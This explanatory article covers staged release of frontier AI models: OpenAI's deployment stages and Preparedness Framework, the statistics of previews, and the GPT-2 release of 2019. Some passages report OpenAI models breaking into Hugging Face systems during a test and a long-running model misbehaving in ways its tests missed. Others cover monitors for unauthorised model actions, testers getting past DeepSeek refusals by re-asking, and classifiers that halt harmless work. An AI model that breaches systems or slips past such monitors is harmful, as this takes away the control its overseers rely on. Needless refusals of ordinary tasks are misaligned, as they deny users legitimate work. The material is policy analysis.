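# Staged release of frontier AI models: cautious rollout and the demand for speed

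## What a staged release is

A staged release introduces a new AI model in steps. The developer lets a few people use the model, studies what happens, and widens access until any customer can use it. Software companies gave beta versions to volunteers long before language models existed. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. Staged release is now publicly disputed in AI because it governs access to these models, and some of what they can do is dangerous if misused. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-2 in steps in 2019 and did the same with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

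Developers say the wait gives them time to find faults and build protections, and gives the people who defend computer systems a head start over attackers. Many of those waiting pay for the service and want the model they have read about. Caution alone doesn't settle whether to wait, because OpenAI also argues for what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems early enough that the company and society learn from their use.

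### From training to general availability

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's progress into three stages: research, internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own staff) and external deployment, the only stage the public sees. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and the protections around it, according to a detailed summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

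During research, OpenAI keeps the model on isolated machines without internet access because it cannot yet rely on the model to behave as intended. Employees then start using it for ordinary work, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so a fault can damage OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI therefore tests the model before employees use it, partly by replaying records of past jobs in Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model handles them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls the evaluation of alignment (the degree to which a model acts as its developers intend) "blocking", meaning that a model has to pass before staff may use it.

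Staff use also serves as a trial. Before outside release, OpenAI reviews the alerts its monitoring raised during that period, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and runs further evaluations of what the model can do and how it behaves. It also red-teams the model, meaning people and automated attackers try to make it fail so that engineers can fix the faults. The company publishes the results in a system card. Outside organisations also test the most capable models, and in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that four of them (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work on its premises.

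A limited preview may come next, in which only selected organisations or testers can use the model. OpenAI first released Astra to a small set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted cyber defenders. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that subscribers to the paid ChatGPT plans and developers who use the API would get access "in the coming days". The API is the interface through which other companies build a model into their own software.

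General availability is the stage at which any customer of the relevant plan or service can use the model. A model can be generally available to subscribers while free users have no access or only a smaller version. The order in which groups get access also varies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that GPT-4.1 reached developers in April 2025 and ChatGPT subscribers a month later, while GPT-5 reached free users before large corporate customers.

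A staged release continues after the model is deployed. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep.

### What a developer can stage

The simplest way to stage a release is by model size. OpenAI brought GPT-5.4 Thinking to ChatGPT on 5 March 2026 and gave free users the smaller GPT-5.4 mini thirteen days later. Developers can also release features separately. OpenAI launched o3-pro, a slow and thorough reasoning model, in June 2025 without image generation. It also staged that launch by user group, giving Pro and Team subscribers access on the first day and business and university accounts access the week after. Access can also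 vary by product. Programmers could use GPT-5-Codex in OpenAI's own coding tools eight days before they could call it through the API.

A developer can also stage a release by region. When OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to subscribers in December 2024, it left out the European Union and the United Kingdom. Or it can give everyone access but limit how much they use the model. For example, paying subscribers who use up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking get the mini version until the limit resets.

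Strictness of safeguards is the least visible dimension and in 2026 probably the most important. The standard version of Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a software flaw can be exploited, while a small group of testers may use the model for advanced security work, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). So three customers using the same model on the same day can have three different sets of permissions. Giving vetted people wider permissions is called trusted access.

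### Why developers stage

Safety is the reason developers give most prominently for staging a release, though a rollout can also be slow for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself.

The release of GPT-4.5 in March 2025 is a simple example. OpenAI had planned to give the model to all subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, on one day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then announced that the rollout would take a few days because serving everyone at once would have required a very low usage limit. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-4.5 delayed in surprise announcement* (2025) linked the change to a shortage of GPUs, the chips that run such models. If, for example, the chips can answer a million requests an hour and ten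 million people have access, each person can make one request every ten hours, compared with one an hour if only a million people have access. Staging the release helps only if the company adds chips or initial demand falls before everyone gets access.

Governments are a third reason for staging a release. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Legislation instead imposes ongoing duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the company's account of how its safety practices fit the requirements of California and the European Union.

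Publicity is another possible motive for staging a release. No developer gives it as a reason, so critics can only infer it from behaviour, as some did with OpenAI as early as GPT-2. The suspicion has some basis. Two days before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Readers could not act on that information, only be impressed or alarmed by it. But a company that sincerely wanted to warn defenders would have published much the same thing, so the announcement is weak evidence of motive.

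The form of a rollout is better evidence of why it was staged. When chips are short, it hardly matters which subscriber goes first, and OpenAI staggered access to GPT-4.5 within a plan that anyone could buy. If the worry is misuse, the user's identity matters a great deal, so the developer chooses who gets access and restricts functions. The two reasons overlap because safeguards also need chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring of training and testing takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity being monitored.

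### How a test result becomes a condition for release

A promise to release a model "when it is safe" gives outsiders nothing to check. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a firmer policy that links measured capabilities to required safeguards. The current version, the second, dates from April 2025 and covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It focuses on severe harm, by which OpenAI means an event that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

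Each area has two thresholds, High for models that multiply an existing threat and Critical for models that create an unprecedented one. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can mount. It might run a whole attack by itself against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws useful to an attacker. A model is Critical if, with the right tools and no human help, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and build working attacks on them in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against such targets given only a general goal.

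The procedure runs as follows:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools attached, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has a score, chosen beforehand, that indicates a possible crossing of the threshold.
2. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper study, for instance by outside experts.
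3. For a model over the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways in which severe harm could come about, match each with protections, state how well those protections work, and estimate the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or proposes different conditions of release. OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

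A High rating blocks outside release until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical rating also requires OpenAI to have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

Under this procedure, staged release is itself a safeguard. Staff may argue in a Safeguards Report that the people who get the model will not use it to cause the harm in question, an argument called "trust-based access". A model that fails the test for general release can therefore pass the test for a preview among vetted organisations without being changed.

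A test result reliably prompts OpenAI to work on safeguards, but the length of the resulting delay depends on when OpenAI's own people are satisfied with them. On a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the contestant breaks into deliberately vulnerable systems, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model might reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It did not name a percentage at which a model becomes High, and the framework contains none. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores along with everything else it knows. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* seems right to complain that the High cyber threshold is vague, that the Critical one appears extremely high, and that it is "very unclear what level of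 assurance would suffice" for the protections against misuse.

OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, but two weeks later it rated Astra Critical under the 2025 thresholds. There is also a dispute about who carries out the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

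### Three things users call delay

Users complain of "delay" in three quite different situations, and the remedy for one does nothing for the others.

Sometimes a company announces a model that most customers cannot use. In June 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, as McNeal (2026) described in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Subscribers without access still have the older model and have lost nothing the company sold them, but they are annoyed that others have something better. Businesses may have a more serious concern if a competitor is one of the partners.

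A missed date is a different grievance, because people make plans around dates. Plus subscribers had a mild form of it when they got GPT-4.5 some days after the date they expected. Companies can avoid the complaint by not giving a date, but then customers don't know how long they will have to wait. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to give a time frame when it announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was coming soon.

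The last complaint, from people who already have the model, is that it refuses or interrupts legitimate work. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity and some that an agent (a model working through a long job by itself) had been running for a long time. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops. A developer who loses a long job this way needs OpenAI's classifiers, the automatic filters that judge each request and action, to raise fewer false alarms, which a shorter preview or an on-time launch would not achieve.

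## The arguments for delay and the objections to it

Cautious release visibly burdens users, who may have to wait for a model or lose a long job to a false alarm. Developers justify these burdens with four arguments: a small release stage reveals faults while few users are affected, safeguards take time to build, defenders can use a head start, and some releases cannot be undone. These arguments are easier to assess separately because they justify delays of very different lengths.

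### A small stage reveals faults cheaply

Suppose a new model does serious damage in one in every thousand tasks, for instance by deleting files it should have left alone. If a few partners run 30,000 tasks, about 30 go wrong, and the developer probably notices after the first few. If everyone gets the model at once and runs a billion tasks before the developer reacts, about a million go wrong.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added safeguards and then let some staff use the model again. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

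A preview in which nothing goes wrong is harder to interpret. Suppose each task independently has a chance p of causing a severe incident. The chance that n tasks all pass without one is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30,000 tasks without a severe incident, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion tasks would produce about 100,000 severe incidents.

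The true rate may be far lower, of course. The trouble is that a preview of this size can't distinguish a very safe model from a moderately dangerous one:

| True rate of severe incidents | Expected number in 30,000 preview tasks | Chance that the preview has none | Expected number in a billion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | almost zero | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% | 100,000 |
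| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 74% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 97% | 1,000 |

A developer would need 300 million tasks without an incident to bring the bound down to ten incidents in a billion tasks, and a preview that large is close to a general release. It is better to widen access in moderate steps. If n tasks have passed without incident and the next stage is ten times as large, the bound for that stage is 3/n × 10n, or about 30 incidents, whatever the value of n. Five such steps take the developer from 30,000 tasks to more than a billion. Widening access in steps only helps if the developer detects incidents quickly and is willing to stop.

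Real previews are also less informative than the formula suggests. One customer may run nearly the same job thousands of times, so 30,000 tasks may provide only as much information as a few hundred varied ones, and tasks with unnoticed incidents are counted as clean.

The formula also assumes that early users resemble later ones, but developers choose vetted partners because they differ from later users. A bank that tests a model on its own systems has no reason to disguise a request, split an attack into innocent-looking pieces or open many accounts. If nobody in the preview tries to misuse the model, n, the number of malicious attempts, is zero however many tasks the partners run, and 3/n gives no bound. The preview can still reveal a good deal about accidents and false alarms.

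Red-teamers fill part of this gap, but they try only the attacks they can think of. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company failed to anticipate with GPT-3, which it first offered as a private beta in 2020. OpenAI had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation and malware. Over the next two years, it stopped hundreds of actors who wanted to use the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's outputs because it expected propagandists to generate long articles, but a pilot study later found that the caps had little effect on violations.

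Some faults appear only when people outside the developer get access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta released with a public demo. Meta withdrew the demo within three days because the public had pointed out risks such as disinformation. A small preview is a good way to find common faults among cooperative users, but it reveals little about what hostile users will do.

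### Safeguards take time to build

A developer may know about a danger but not yet have protection against it. Solaiman writes that developers can use the time between stages to reduce risk, for example by monitoring for malicious users and researching possible harms. Developers can add controls long after a release, but Solaiman argues that controls are most effective when they are in place at release. There is no standard interval between stages, and substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

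OpenAI's work in the summer of 2026 shows why safeguards take time to build. Its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test, and early evidence suggested that Astra might be dangerous in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy. Engineers strengthened the isolation of machines that ran model-written code, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and extended monitoring. They had to check workloads one by one, and a significant number were still on hold when the company published its account. Although this was a pause in training, safeguards for a public launch need the same kind of slow engineering.

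Extra time can also make safeguards less irritating. OpenAI's first monitoring system for its long-running model was deliberately conservative, and the company then tuned it to interrupt legitimate work less often. A developer that launches sooner may have to use cruder filters, so two common user demands, earlier access and fewer false refusals, partly conflict.

The weakness of this argument is that it could justify delay indefinitely, since engineers can always improve a safeguard. It is convincing when the developer can name the safeguard it is building and the result that would show it is ready. As the last section described, OpenAI's framework leaves that result largely to the judgement of its own staff. Developers also need to see a model in use to build some safeguards. OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse,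 and much of that confidence came from watching people use GPT-3.

### Defenders can use a head start

A model that finds software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers. If defenders have it first, they can repair some flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic followed this reasoning in 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the phrase "defender's window" for a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may be temporary.

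The window closes when attackers can get a comparable model from anyone. The most likely source is an open-weight model, because its developer can't monitor who uses it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model in cybersecurity in October 2026 and matched the performance closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

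The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter lag that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 separate cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack. On the separate tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the second result less weight because it rests on fewer tests. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened again between summer and autumn. Epoch AI put the lag in general ability lower, at an average of four months in the first part of 2026.

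These figures allow a rough calculation. If defenders need three months to find and fix the important flaws, and their customers need two more to install the fixes, the work takes five months. A lag of six and a half months would leave six weeks to spare, but a lag of four months would be a month too short.

The lag also limits how long a preview is useful. A two-month preview gives defenders two months before the public version appears, but a nine-month preview gives them only about six and a half, because after that attackers can download something comparable. For the last two and a half months, the developer withholds the model from legitimate users with little gain in security. The estimate is crude, since two models with similar scores may differ in reliability, and a rival with weak safeguards could end the head start sooner. Time the model spends inside the company before defenders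 receive it may also shorten the head start, unless open-weight developers need the released model to catch up.

When a comparable open-weight model arrives, it may have almost no protections. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that, in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible military or terrorist uses. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

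Security fixes can help attackers too. In a report of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working one-click attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who publishes a fix therefore has to get it onto people's computers quickly.

How society uses a delay matters more than the delay itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) distinguishes controlling who gets a capability, as staged release does, from adaptation, which means reducing the harm once people have it. In the paper's example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff names and contact details harder to find (avoidance), train people to recognise the emails and restrict access to sensitive files (defence),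 or plant false documents among the real ones so that a theft does less damage (remedy).

Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling access becomes less practical as more developers can afford to build a given capability. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. On this view, a head start is valuable because it gives people time to adapt, so a developer that delays a model without helping anyone prepare wastes most of the delay.

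### Some releases are irreversible

The case for caution is strongest where a mistake is permanent. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why by treating a model as both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Once a developer hands over the file, it can't take the file back or stop the recipient from passing it on. If the developer instead keeps the file on its own servers and gives people remote access to the tool, it can watch for abuse, change the rules and shut users out.

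Structured access, Shevlane's name for the second arrangement, needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what, either through the model's own behaviour or through procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system or building a copy without those limits. Use controls do little alone, because someone who has the model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing.

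Releasing only part of the information doesn't solve the problem. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its outputs were often offensive. Users either couldn't run it or found substitute code online and had the whole system. For a similar reason, Shevlane does not count the GPT-2 release as structured access. OpenAI published smaller versions first, but these were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and OpenAI couldn't control what people did with them after downloading them.

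Solaiman places release options on a scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open, which adds components such as the training data. As a system becomes more open, outsiders can study it more thoroughly, but the developer finds it harder to control the risks. A developer can stop at any level but can't reliably move back from downloadable to hosted.

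A developer may not get to choose when a release moves to the next stage. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights (the trained parameters), but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Meta's language model Llama leaked one week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Any plan for a limited preview that gives partners the weights has to allow for leaks.

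The release of an open-weight model can't be undone, which justifies a longer wait than for a hosted model with the same abilities. OpenAI made such a distinction in the summer of 2025, when it delayed an open-weight model but released the hosted GPT-5 to everyone at once. However, a developer that withdraws a hosted model still can't recall attack code the model has already written.

### Why iterative deployment also limits delay

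OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, explains why the company releases models step by step. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, broadly a system that can do any mental task as well as a person) to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers could prepare only by treating weaker systems with more caution than they deserved, which OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

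The argument for iterative deployment supports staged release, because a developer can learn from a small group before it exposes a large one. It also counts against long secrecy, because nobody learns how outsiders would misuse a model that stays inside the company. If the company keeps three successive models to itself and releases the fourth, the public has to adapt to four steps of progress at once. So a developer should give some outsiders early access and widen it as evidence comes in, instead of perfecting the model in private.

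Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the company's wording. He argued that the statement subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The 3/n calculation gives some support to his objection. If release is the default until somebody proves danger, 30,000 tasks without a severe incident seem to justify going ahead, although that result is compatible with 100,000 severe incidents in a billion tasks.

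OpenAI says in its statement that the risks of a future model may become unacceptable even relative to its benefits, in which case the company might limit access to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. Learning from deployment works only if small failures come before large ones. It is a good policy for spam and most accidents but a poor one for dangers whose first clear sign could be a disaster, so for those a developer has to rely more on testing and containment before release.

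### Objections and replies

Many critics say that delay is pointless because rivals will release something similar anyway. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that governments no longer believed they could keep these capabilities from malicious users, and agreed. OpenAI also accepts much of the critics' premise, writing in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced cyber capability is unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long.

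The reply to the objection that others will release a similar model anyway is that they will do so several months later, and defenders can repair a lot of software in that time. The objection is decisive against an indefinite delay, and against holding back a model that is barely better than what people can already download. It is much weaker when a model is a large advance on everything else. Developers could also agree to slow down together, and OpenAI proposes combining collective action by laboratories with government measures that change their incentives and help with monitoring. An agreement among American companies would still exclude Chinese open-weight developers.

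Delay also deprives people of the model's benefits. Bernardi and colleagues call the underlying problem a "Use-Misuse Tradeoff", because a restriction that stops a bioterrorist from learning virology may also stop a student or a scientist working on a disease. How much a delay matters depends on the size of the benefit. If a new model is worth $10 million a day more than the one people already have, a 30-day delay costs $300 million. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of a $200 billion harm by at least 0.15 percentage points. If the model is worth $1 billion a day, the delay has to lower the probability by 15 points, which is a large reduction to expect from a 30-day delay.

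Nobody can measure such probabilities well, so the calculation won't settle a dispute about a particular launch. It does show why a short delay for a dangerous model is easy to defend, and why delay becomes harder to defend with every month. Trusted access reduces the loss by letting in some of the people with the most to gain, such as security researchers, but it does less for a small charity or a lone programmer who needs the same protection and has no contacts at the developer.

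Another objection is that staged release concentrates power. Solaiman notes that a few rich companies already control the data and computing power that large models need, and that a company that restricts access makes critical decisions for everyone else. Shevlane argues that structured access doesn't have to leave those decisions with the developer, since governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as governments decide who may buy alcohol.

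Shevlane also doubts that open release distributes power in the way its supporters hope. Open release lets people use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and people who already have power may benefit most. An employee can't install AI surveillance software on the boss's computer, however freely available it is. This argument is a good answer to the claim that openness makes people equal, but it doesn't justify letting a company with a commercial interest pick the partners, which is what usually happens.

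Outside testing is the best reply to the suspicion that warnings of danger are advertising. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023, so the warnings about those models were not only advertising. The outside assessors at OpenAI, who work under rules on conflicts of interest and publication, can add to such evidence. But a warning can be accurate and also good for business. Tests can confirm that a model is dangerous without showing that the developer needs another two months, or that its chosen partners are the right people to have the model in the meantime.

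## GPT-2, 2019: one model published in four sizes

OpenAI first faced most of these objections in 2019 over GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could continue a prompt for a page or more in a matching style. But it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and only about half its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics such as Brexit. By May 2024, a programmer could train the smallest version from scratch for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

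### What OpenAI feared and what it released

OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gives four examples of possible misuse: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. People could already write all of these by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would make them cheap to produce in bulk. It therefore published a research paper and the smallest model, and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it wasn't sure it was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

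OpenAI did not announce a plan to publish in stages until May. It then described staged release as the gradual release of "a family of models over time", with a pause after each model to study the effects.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
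| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report on the release, and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector of GPT-2 text |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older articles still use those figures.)

Between releases, OpenAI let outside researchers study the models it had not yet published. By August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied how readers respond to generated disinformation, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked after someone had retrained GPT-2 on a specialised subject.

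OpenAI also listed the factors it had considered before the May release, including how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how much human help the model needed, how soon others would build something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It gave no threshold for any of these, so outsiders could not have predicted the date of the next release from the evidence.

By November other developers had released larger language models, so holding back the last version could no longer do much to protect anyone. OpenAI still kept to its plan because it wanted to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release.

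### How convincing the text was, and how easy to detect

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell asked people to judge whether news articles were credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the GPT-2 samples and periodically selected some to show to readers, as the staff of a disinformation operation might. The result is therefore better evidence about what a person can do with GPT-2 than about the fully automated production of fake content, one of the dangers OpenAI had named in February.

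The Cornell researchers later compared the sizes by asking people to rate the credibility of the text. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. That is partly sensible, because once people have the 774-million model, a further release adds only the difference between the two. But a developer could justify almost any release this way by making the steps small enough. The increase from the 355-million model to the 774-million one was 0.65 points, more than three times the final increase of 0.19. OpenAI had already taken that larger step in August, in the same post in which it said that research on credibility had made it more cautious.

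OpenAI's own detector, a trained language model, caught about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's output, which OpenAI judged too low for the detector to work alone. OpenAI had estimated in August that a deployed system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose a social network checks a million posts, GPT-2 wrote 1% of them, and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of the posts people wrote. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 generated posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. If the detector is right 99.9% of the time on both kinds of post, only about one flag in eleven is wrong.

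Retraining the model made its text harder to detect. The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got it to write propaganda for each ideology. Automatic detectors did poorly on this propaganda, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The work showed that the misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted to do it or would gain much over writing propaganda without the model.

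### Two students rebuild the model

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, released a replication of the full-size GPT-2. Anyone could download it more than two months before OpenAI published its own full-size model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided.

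The researchers who replicated GPT-2 started from the code of Grover, a news-writing model built by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and changed it to match GPT-2's training objective. OpenAI hadn't released the training data, so they rebuilt it from the published description. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, then removed near-duplicates and very short documents. The resulting model had similar perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) to GPT-2 on most test datasets.

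Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay relied on the model being hard to copy, and that many people could copy it. They also thought large language models were the best tool for detecting generated text, so defenders needed them too. OpenAI had published sample texts from every model size in May, which weakens the second argument because researchers could train detectors on those texts without having the model. But the samples didn't help anyone who wanted to study retrained versions.

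OpenAI wrote in February that some researchers could copy GPT-2, but that its strategy would limit how many did so at first and give everyone more time for discussion. By that standard the delay worked for about six months. It was a poor barrier against government propagandists, for whom $50,000 is a small sum, but a better one against a lone spammer.

Other groups also withheld models voluntarily. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but said in August that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face and the makers of Grover also adopted staged release. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

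Voluntary restraint of this kind fails as soon as one group publishes. If six groups can publish and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that none does is 0.8^6, or about 26%. Persuading one more group to wait helps only slightly if several others can still publish.

### The quarrel over publication

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. Nolan (2025) recalled in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI had given selected news outlets limited access to a demo, so some journalists could try a model that most researchers could not examine. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's email to journalists was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. OpenAI's representatives said they were more concerned about text generators in general than about this one,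 but the headlines presented GPT-2 itself as the danger. The announcement does not contain the words "too dangerous to release", although The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still attributed them to OpenAI in 2026.

The complaint about openness was more substantial. Researchers check each other's results by rerunning them, and they couldn't do that with GPT-2. Lawfare reported that some commentators suggested the company rename itself "ClosedAI". Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, called the approach counterproductive in a discussion covered by VentureBeat. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were being cautious because they were not highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm. Much of the disagreement was over whether OpenAI had to justify releasing the model, as this reply assumes, or withholding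 it, as academic custom would require.

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published both an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model and an essay that called the decision to withhold it justified. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued for release because few people had done so thoughtfully, but took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed OpenAI's attempt to start a discussion, even if they did not find GPT-2 especially risky.

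The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation of AI companies and research groups, tried to work out a procedure for handling such disputes. In early March it held a dinner with OpenAI at which guests acted as an imaginary company's review panel and decided whether to publish an invented advance, for example in generating video or finding software flaws. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley concluded from the exercise that a laboratory acting alone can probably only delay a capability by a few months or years, since others are likely to be working on the same thing. They wrote that a laboratory should therefore ask what protections people can put in place during the delay. Many guests also thought it easier to prevent misuse when choosing and designing a project than after finishing it.

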